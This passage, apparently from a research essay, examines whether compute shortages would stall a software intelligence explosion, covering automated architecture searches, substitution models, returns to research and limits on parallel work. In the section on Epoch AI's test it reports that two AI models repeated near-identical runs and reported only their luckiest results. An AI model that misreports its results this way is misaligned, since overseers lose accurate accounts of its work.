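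Reinforcement learning on reasoning has the same problem, because it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Researchers could measure how a model's success rate rises with pretraining compute and estimate when it would be high enough for training to start working. Forecasting how much the training would then improve the model would be harder. Forethought notes that, in several studies, models that were too small did not learn the variety of behaviors that reasoning requires. Small models may therefore be a poor guide to the final result even when they sometimes succeed.

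A company can avoid part of this difficulty by starting its experiments from an existing strong model. But it would still have no small-scale evidence about methods that work only in models stronger than any it has trained.

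## What automated searches for better architectures have found

Since before the transformer was invented, researchers have written programs that search for better architectures by training many small models and keeping the best designs. These searches are the closest thing to a direct test of what a software-only process could find. Some of the improvements they found also worked in models more than 50 times larger, but all of them refined kinds of networks that people had already invented. Compute was rarely the main obstacle. The early programs had no practical way to reach a design like the transformer, and the recent ones, which use language models, seem to be limited more by the quality of their ideas and judgment than by compute.

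### A search that could not find attention

About seven months before the transformer appeared, two Google researchers published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). They used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes a network as a series of choices. The program trains that network, scores it on held-out data and uses the score as a reward, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to good designs. For language, they searched for a replacement for the LSTM's cell, the set of calculations that an LSTM repeats for each token.

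Every candidate cell combined the current token x and the previous output h in eight places, for example as tanh(W₁x + W₂h). It then merged the eight results in pairs until one was left. At each step the controller chose addition or element-by-element multiplication, followed by one of four simple functions. It also chose where to connect the cell's memory. These choices allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the search tried 15,000.

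The best cell lowered the record perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, from 66.0 to 62.4. Nearly half of that gain came from using a larger model. With 25 million parameters, about as many as the previous record holder, the cell reached 64.0. It also raised the score of an English–German translation system by 0.5 BLEU without retuning.

Testing all 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells would not have found the transformer, because none of them was a form of attention. Each cell could use only the current token and a fixed-length memory, while attention draws on all the earlier tokens.

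Zoph and Le knew about attention but didn't include it among the parts their controller could use to build a cell. The controller used a version of attention to decide which layers to connect when designing image networks, and the translation system in their test had an attention module.

Later work on recurrent cells confirms that a lack of compute was not the problem. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) describes a search in which the candidates share parameters, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch. The search took about ten hours on one consumer graphics card, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours Zoph and Le used. It found a cell with a perplexity more than 6 points lower than theirs, but it was still a recurrent cell. Three years after the transformer, *AdvantageNAS* (2020) also tested its search method on recurrent cells, built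 from five simple operations.

### Improving the transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search program that started from the transformer and had attention among its ready-made layers. The program kept a population of 100 designs. It repeatedly picked the best of 30 randomly chosen designs, changed some of that design's settings at random, trained the result and removed the worst of another 30. About 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs were possible, and the researchers found that they had to start from the transformer to get strong results.

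One of their difficulties supports the Chicago group's view. They looked for a test that would use less compute, by training on less data or stopping early, and still predict how well a design would do after full training, but found none that was good enough. They therefore searched on the full English–German translation task, where training one transformer takes ten hours on one of Google's TPU v2 chips, and used 200 chips at once. To save compute, they gave longer training only to designs that were above average so far, and accepted that this might discard some that would have improved late.

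The Evolved Transformer scored 29.8 BLEU, compared with 28.4 for the big transformer of 2017. But a well-tuned ordinary transformer reaches 29.2, according to *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), so the new architecture may account for less than half of the 1.4-point gain. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search that found the Evolved Transformer at up to $150,000. It describes another method that costs about $1,250 per search and whose designs did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

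Next, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave the search program much smaller building blocks, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of them, but the program could assemble it from them, so in principle this search could have invented the transformer.

In practice, the search also had to start from the transformer. Of the random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers compared random starting points with the transformer in small searches, each using ten chips for ten hours, and concluded that searching without a strong starting point was infeasible.

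One automated search started from the transformer and tested about 25,000 variants with roughly 35 million parameters each. Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of the feed-forward network's activation function, which had only replaced negative numbers with zero. The other blends each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it.

To reach the same quality as Primer, the ordinary transformer needed at least 1.7 times as much compute at 35 million parameters and about three times as much at 1.9 billion. By the six-FLOP rule, the larger runs took up to 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute allowed for fully training one model in the search. So small experiments were enough to find a gain that held at much larger scale.

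Primer's gain over the transformer probably doesn't grow with scale, although some of the figures suggest that it does. When So and colleagues chose the best model size for each level of compute, the scaling curves of the two architectures were roughly parallel. The gain grew when they kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, because the transformer's loss leveled off sooner. They point out that anyone could inflate a gain this way by training the baseline for longer than is efficient. They also left a much wider feed-forward network out of the final design because it helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models.

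### Language models that write the code

In newer searches, a language model proposes changes and writes the code for them, so the program doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of operations. At first, the language models struggled even to carry out other people's ideas. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave them 19 tasks from the nanoGPT speedruns. In each task, the model received the training code behind one record and had to match the speed of the next. The researchers measured the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

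share = (old time − model's time) ÷ (old time − new record)

In about a year, people had cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes. Models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled to reproduce the individual improvements, even when given pseudocode or a short paper explaining the change.

A much more ambitious search appeared the same summer under the title "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, the later version, describe how their system, ASI-Arch, tried to improve linear attention. This kind of network replaces the transformer's growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The search began with DeltaNet, whose memory is a matrix S. For a new token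 with key k and value v, DeltaNet looks up what the memory already returns for that key, which is Sk, and then corrects the error:

new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

where β sets the size of the correction.

ASI-Arch's language models drew on summaries of about 100 papers and the results of earlier experiments. They trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each. About 1,350 beat DeltaNet, and the researchers retested roughly 150 of these at 340 million parameters, where 105 still did well. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. All five had higher average scores than DeltaNet, by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points. Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

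These gains are real but small. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. They also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet would have done better if they had been given equal chip time instead.

Few of the ideas were new. When the team had a language model trace where each design's components came from, it attributed about 52% to published papers, 38% to earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed under 7% to original ideas. Most of the successful designs added gates and extra paths to DeltaNet. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same numbers of experiments and successful designs, so it doesn't add independent evidence on architecture. It also applies the approach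 to training data and training algorithms.

The strongest recent result comes from Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave each of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a background in a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a later relative of DeltaNet. They could change how its memory worked, but not the network's depth, width or feed-forward layers. A new design had to take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as Gated DeltaNet-2.

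Over 80 rounds, the team trained 63 designs with 150 million parameters each, and the best was Context-First DeltaNet. It adds a vector to the matrix memory and uses both to predict each token's value. The network first adjusts the vector, which is the same for every query, and then uses the matrix to correct the remaining error. The team also trained the old and new designs with 1.3 billion parameters and nearly 60 times as much compute. They gave both designs about the same compute at each size.

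| Measure | Old, 150M | New, 150M | Old, 1.3B | New, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts in a long text (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design was still better at the larger size, but most of its advantages had shrunk. Its lead in finding facts fell from 4.0 points to 0.4, and its perplexity advantage on WikiText fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. Its advantage grew only on the common-sense score.

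In the team's comparison of search goals, agents that tried only to lower perplexity found a design that did much better on LAMBADA but worse on the other three measures. This result matters for simpler systems such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a widely copied 2026 program that uses a similar goal. Its 630-line script has a language model edit training code and run an experiment, then keeps the change if the result improves, according to 新浪网's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026). A team at Amazon adapted autoresearch to improve book recommendations.

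A program that keeps only immediate improvements can also get stuck. Context-First DeltaNet, for example, came out of an experiment in which one agent changed the order in which the two memories learn. This lowered perplexity but hurt the other scores. Another agent worked out why and reversed the order.

Other systems have searched more widely, but their published results also build on existing designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1% but left the architecture unchanged. *CliffSearch* (2026) started from three human-designed transformers and combined them into a new variant. The winning design's loss was 0.007, far too low for ordinary text, so the test must have been very easy. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent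 that examines a nanochat model during training and can change the model's architecture, data or training method before the run ends.

### Would more compute have helped?

The searches used little compute by the standards of current AI companies. The estimates below use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, except the one for Primer, which uses an assumed chip speed of 40% of peak.

| Search | Designs tested | FLOP per design | FLOP for the search | Time on one H100 |
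|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cells, 2016 | 15,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 days |
| Primer, 2021 | 25,000 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 53 days |
| ASI-Arch, 2025 (first stage) | 1,773 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 6 days |
| Context-First DeltaNet, 2026 | 63 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 25 days |

Even Zoph and Le's 2016 search used more compute than the 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train all the published models in the original transformer paper. The search tried 15,000 recurrent cells, while the transformer's inventors used their compute to test a better idea.

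Experiments can take much more chip time than the table suggests. ASI-Arch's first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or more than five GPU-hours per design. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for one design in about five minutes. Some of the extra time went into testing, and small models with unusual layers run inefficiently on these chips. Better engineering could therefore have allowed many more experiments on the same hardware.

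Primer's program could build attention, but random changes were very unlikely to produce it. As an illustration, if attention took nine correct instructions and a random choice got each one right once in a hundred tries, the program would need about 10¹⁸ tries to get all nine right. At 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per try, that is 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 70 million times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. An evolutionary search can need far fewer tries if each partial step improves the model, but half of an attention layer probably doesn't help. A researcher who already knows why attention helps can write all nine instructions at once.

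To test more directly how much ideas matter, Liu and colleagues changed how the agents worked while keeping the number of rounds and the compute per design fixed. They combined the gains in perplexity, common sense and retrieval into a single score, where the old design scored zero. The full team reached 1.04. Without the different backgrounds, the agents reached 0.54 and stopped improving after round 22. Agents that lost their private notes between rounds reached 0.56. Each figure comes from one search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

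Tests of whole research projects support the same conclusion. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. The target was the improvement from a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced the method. If the chips were H100s, each AI had about 100 times the compute used to train the models published in the original transformer paper.

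GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain at equal training time, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical runs and reported the luckiest results, which made their methods look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper on the human method still failed to match that method's gain, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

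Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found a similar weakness. They gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each of two open-ended questions about machine learning. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and compute unused. Researchers who had written papers on the same two questions scored its work 2 and 1 out of 6. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also finds that compute is not the bottleneck for such systems.

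These results don't rule out the Chicago group's concern about advances that help only at large scale. ASI-Arch retested designs at 340 million parameters only if they had won at 20 million, and Liu's team scaled up only its best small design. Such searches can show that many small-scale gains carry over, but not how many good designs the first test rejected. To find out, researchers would have to train a random sample of the rejected designs at the larger size.

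### What the newest systems might do

The older searches failed to find a new class of architecture, but this is weak evidence of what a language model could do in late 2026, because a random search doesn't use any knowledge of what attention is for. A capable model with the knowledge available in early 2017 could read the earlier work on attention and propose a translation model built from attention alone, as the human team did.

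A system that had the idea for the transformer would also have needed to persist with it, because the human team's early prototype was no better than an LSTM. Fable 5.1 gave up after a few poor results when it tried to reproduce the method in Epoch AI's test, and a system that did the same would probably have dropped the transformer at that stage.

Progress has been fast, though. In early 2025 language models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. By October 2026 a team of them had found a new improvement that still worked in a model almost nine times larger. Owen and Bye expect that systems from a year earlier would have done far worse than the ones they tested. Developers of the latest architecture searches fixed most of the network in advance, so the agents had little chance to invent a new class of architecture. The leading companies say they are building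 automated researchers, and they may have better unpublished results.

A direct test would be hard to run because every current model's training data includes text about the transformer. Researchers would have to train a strong model only on text from before June 2017, give it a few chips and ask it to design an architecture that beats the LSTM. Epoch AI's test applies the same idea to a smaller advance, using a paper that was not in the models' training data. The test went out of date before the researchers had finished writing it up, because the next models had probably learned the answer in training.

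## What this implies for a software intelligence explosion

If a company automated its researchers but had a fixed stock of chips, the speed of its software progress would depend on how well extra researchers could substitute for extra compute. The history of the transformer suggests that a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion at the start. But some software advances yield larger gains at larger scales, which is a separate reason to expect slower progress once compute stops growing.

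### The compute-bottleneck argument

Researchers at Epoch AI and Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, have both discussed the problem using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is cognitive labor from human and automated researchers. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, which is unrelated to the α in scaling laws, sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and a shortage of either holds back progress however much there is of the other.

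Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The elasticity measures how strongly a company shifts toward one input when the other becomes more expensive.

Suppose compute stays fixed at 1 and α is 0.5. The formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so the pace cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, this cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α·L^(1−α), which has no cap.

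| ρ | σ | Pace with 10x labor | With 1,000x | With 100,000x | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 66x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 316x | No cap |

The Epoch AI researchers had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient. Davidson reconstructs the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives caps on the pace of progress from about 2x to 100x. The pace would eventually fall below even these caps, because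 ideas get harder to find.

Some forecasts leave out labor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the compute used in experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to keep the model simple. This rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so the forecast isn't evidence against one.

### Do factories tell us much about AI research?

Davidson doubts it because the studies behind these estimates usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an explosion would multiply labor by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

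Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. One explanation is that companies need time to reorganize their work around an input that has become plentiful. Fast automated researchers might reorganize in days or weeks.

Davidson considers a cap below 10x implausible and has some doubts about one below 30x. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. With 1,000 times today's labor, the pace would be 10x at ρ = −0.2 and 32x at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times, it would be 20x and 316x. He therefore expects compute to matter mostly in the later stages of an explosion. But he bases the 10x and 30x limits on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, so they are not independent evidence.

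Greenblatt objected to the formula on different grounds. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labor by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and the two inputs were in balance today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which seems wrong. Davidson accepted this as a good argument against the simple version of the model.

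In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much compute as a current AI company but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that if this company would make much less progress, a company with a huge automated workforce should make much more, unless today's companies happen to be at almost exactly the point where extra labor stops helping. Davidson replied that such a coincidence is possible, and that companies' demand for more chips shows that compute is already scarce. But companies also pay top researchers very high salaries, so labor must be scarce too.

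### Counting experiments instead of chips

Researchers need compute mainly to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment uses. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. In a software intelligence explosion, both labor and the number of experiments would therefore grow. Davidson thinks this undermines the bottleneck argument, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

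A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. The number of these depends on the size of the largest runs:

near-frontier experiments = total compute for experiments ÷ (1% of a frontier run)

A company with 100,000 H100s gets about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If it used all of that for experiments, it could run about 10 a month at 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute, about 480 at 1% of GPT-4's, or 10 million at the size of the big transformer of 2017. On these figures, compute would hardly limit the discovery of an advance like the transformer, but it could severely limit validation at larger scales.

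Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, as Greenblatt argued. Second, training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of AI compute that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed.

This second answer is weaker than it looks, because a single company can keep the number of experiments constant by expanding its total compute as fast as its training runs. One commenter gave the example of a company that uses half as much compute for experiments as for its main run, so it can always run 500 experiments at 0.1% of that run's size. Davidson thought that companies had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

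Josephson replied that the experiments leading companies call small now use enough chips to reveal many compute-dependent advances. If so, progress may have continued because the smaller experiments grew too. With a fixed stock of chips, these experiments would stop growing. But frontier runs would also stop growing, so the number of near-frontier experiments would at least stop falling.

Scale-dependent gains may also have kept measured progress fast while researchers found fewer new ideas. They also weaken the point about experiments needing less compute. An advance that cuts the compute for a frontier run by a factor of 100 may cut it by only a factor of 5 for a small run. The company would get a much better frontier model, but could run only five times as many small experiments of the kind it ran before.

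Davidson's broadest argument is that a company needs only one route that works. The formula describes a process limited by its scarcest input, but AI research may be more flexible. A company could extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments, improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have its models produce better training data. It would put its effort into whichever route needs the least compute. Researchers have measured large gains from better data at small scale, which makes this plausible. But most of these routes still require a final check on a large model.

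### What companies' spending suggests

AI companies' choices offer more direct evidence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated

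ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The constant can differ between companies. They found a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. With the equal weights used above, a thousandfold increase in labor would then speed up progress by a factor of about 330, with no cap.

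Another version of the analysis replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. In this version, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

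So the answer depends almost entirely on whether research needs compute in general or experiments close to the frontier. In an online version of the work, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier assumption if they had to pick one. They took the evidence to mean that compute could be a major bottleneck, but because the data were weak, they changed their views only moderately.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. They knew of one figure, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so the second estimate can't show how companies trade experiments against researchers. It reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. A commenter pointed out that the method gives OpenAI about $30 million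 of research compute for 2023 and 2024 together, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Undercounting by the same factor everywhere wouldn't affect σ, but the undercount may have varied.

The near-frontier version also includes a multiplier, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the run itself, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so its value doesn't affect their result. But automated researchers might get better at extrapolating. If x rose from 100 to 10,000, the same chips could run a hundred times as many useful experiments. A large workforce could work on raising x by tuning small runs more carefully and finding out which results carry over to large models.

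Whitfill and Wu also worked out when an explosion would follow. In their model the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

where F is research effort from the formula above and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work. With research compute fixed, a σ above 1 makes an explosion possible if φ + λ is greater than 1. A σ below 1 requires φ itself to be greater than 1. In that case even a constant human workforce would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

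In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed out that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. If A multiplies experiments as well as labor, F grows in proportion to A, and the condition is φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu agreed this was a good point. The argument doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because a better algorithm improves the frontier run and the experiment equally. A company could get around this by keeping its target level of ability fixed for a while and training models to reach it with less and less compute.

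### What a cut in compute would do

Greenblatt guessed that if a company kept its human researchers but lost four-fifths of its compute, its algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. He assumed the pace is proportional to the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2.

Greenblatt expects a fivefold cut in a company's compute to slow progress by about 3.5x once AI systems do all the research. The researchers then run on the chips too, so the company has a fifth as many researchers as well as a fifth of the compute for experiments. He gave the number of parallel researchers an exponent of 0.25, because adding researchers helps less than making them faster. Combined with the exponent of 0.5 for experiment compute, this gives a slowdown of 5^(0.5 + 0.25), or about 3.3x, which he rounded up. If he is right, export controls on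 chips will slow a country's AI research more after automation than before it.

Automated researchers and their experiments would compete for the same chips. If a company uses 20% of its chips to run the researchers and the rest for experiments, each researcher has only four times as much compute for experiments as it uses for thinking. As the researchers become more efficient, the company can run more of them, and each one's share of the experiment compute shrinks. Greenblatt expects experiments on existing models to need less compute at about the same rate, but thinks that training runs from scratch would have to become smaller relative to the frontier. A software-only process would therefore rely more and more on small experiments, and its progress would depend heavily on how well their results carry over to larger training runs.

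Researchers can learn little about ρ from a moderate cut in compute. For a fivefold cut with the same human researchers, the formula gives a slowdown of 2.2x if ρ is 0 and 2.5x if ρ is −0.4. For a hundredfold cut, the slowdowns are 10x and about 26x. To tell these values of ρ apart, researchers would have to compare teams with very different amounts of compute.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for tests of this kind in November 2025, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. They suggested giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also proposed larger tests of whether improvements carry over from small models, and controlled experiments on how much progress comes from data. They acknowledged that few organizations could run a test at frontier scale, because it takes as much compute as a frontier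 run.

### The returns to research

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to software research, r. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research effort to make the next round faster. If r is below 1, the feedback loop weakens and progress slows.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They expressed growth as continuous yearly rates, on which tripling in a year is 1.1. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending:

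r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

If compute is fixed, only the third of research effort that comes from labor can grow, so the effective value falls to about 0.3.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho revises one of these numbers. He now thinks software progress has been about 10x a year, counting reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Growth of 10x a year is a rate of 2.3, which would raise r to 2.0, or to 0.67 with compute fixed, which is still below 1.

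Davidson reached a higher figure by a different route. He started from an estimate for image recognition and made a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Models also improve through training and tools added after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
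| Researchers can't draw on easy improvements at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

He gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final estimate. The adjustment for smarter researchers doubles r, and without it his estimate would be about 0.6. Nobody has a good way to work out how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is equivalent to, so we can't tell from the evidence whether r is above or below 1.

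### What scale-dependent gains add

Most of these calculations count the growing gains from old advances as new discoveries, which raises r. If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency doubles every 7 months, r appears to be about 1.7. But Forethought calculated that, for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled only every 13 months without the growth in training compute. At that rate, r is about 0.9.

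Earlier forecasting models include the compute that researchers use for experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI, that combine experiment compute with the compute used to automate research tasks. But Ho knows of no model that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. He concludes that existing estimates could greatly exaggerate the effect of research effort.

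Davidson had allowed for part of this when he lowered r from 3 to 1.7. He used two estimates of how quickly efficiency improved in image recognition. One, from OpenAI, was a doubling every 16 months at a fixed level of ability. The other, which allowed for larger models, was a doubling every 9 months. He multiplied r by 9/16, which is close to the 7/13 from language models. Ho's argument is therefore a strong objection to estimates without this correction, but Davidson's figure of 1.2 already includes a rough version of it.

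Ho thinks scale-dependent gains make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. Automated researchers might find new methods that help enormously at today's largest scale, or many smaller ones that help at every scale. They might also build better training data and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and gains from these might depend less on scale. He suspects all of this is hard, because otherwise people would have done it already. But the fact that people haven't done it is weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a workforce thousands of times larger, especially if its members are smarter than any human researcher.

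In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that such gains could also make an explosion more likely. It compares possible improvements to a series of pools. Each pool opens only when training runs reach a certain size, and researchers then gradually exhaust it. If most past progress came from newly opened pools, progress with compute fixed would probably be slower than the historical trend. But a future pool could be much richer than earlier ones. An explosion that began when companies could train models with 10³² FLOP might draw on many algorithms that would be useless at 10²⁷.

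Measurements support the argument for slower progress, though they come from small models. The argument for richer pools rests mainly on the possibility that the future will differ from the past. Forethought adds an analogy with biology, in which the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that other primate brains can't. This suggests that the date of automation matters, because a company that automates its research later will probably have more chips to start with, but it doesn't show whether the next pool will be richer or poorer.

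### Limits to working in parallel

Even with plenty of compute, a million researchers may not make progress a thousand times as fast as a thousand. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that most growth models allow for diminishing returns but still let enough researchers achieve any amount of progress in any period. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before they can work on the next.

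AI research has the same problem, since each step of a training run depends on the one before. The base transformer of 2017 was trained for 100,000 steps, which took 12 hours. With a thousand times as many machines, the team could have trained a thousand variants at once, but it would still have had to wait 12 hours for the final results before using them to design the next variants. A year has time for about 730 such rounds, or 12 if each round takes a month. Small experiments therefore save time as well as compute, provided that their results carry over to larger models.

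Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's ideas and combine their results. Copies of the same model can share code and experimental records instantly, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when machines replace people. But the copies also share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In Liu and colleagues' search for linear attention designs, the team of agents did about twice as well when each had a background in a different field, which fits Trammell's suggestion.

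Trammell calls the tools for dividing and combining research "parallelization technology". He distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual models are right and an explosion can follow.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off a continuing acceleration.

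No one has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving AI agent teams of different sizes the same task, such as making nanoGPT train faster, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that limit. This experiment could run on small models, so it would cost much less than a test of near-frontier validation.

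His argument mainly concerns the number of researchers. Smarter researchers could still speed up progress, since they would need fewer rounds to reach the same result. Faster chips would shorten each round, but a software-only process cannot rely on them.

### Consequences for limits on compute

One of Forethought's two policy conclusions concerns proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, although the proposal describes such restrictions as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

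If training efficiency triples every year, then after five years a run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is 243 times the cap. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, it would match a run about 25 times the cap. So if most gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs alone would stay effective much longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But better data and post-training could shorten that time, because the 13-month figure leaves out most of their effect.

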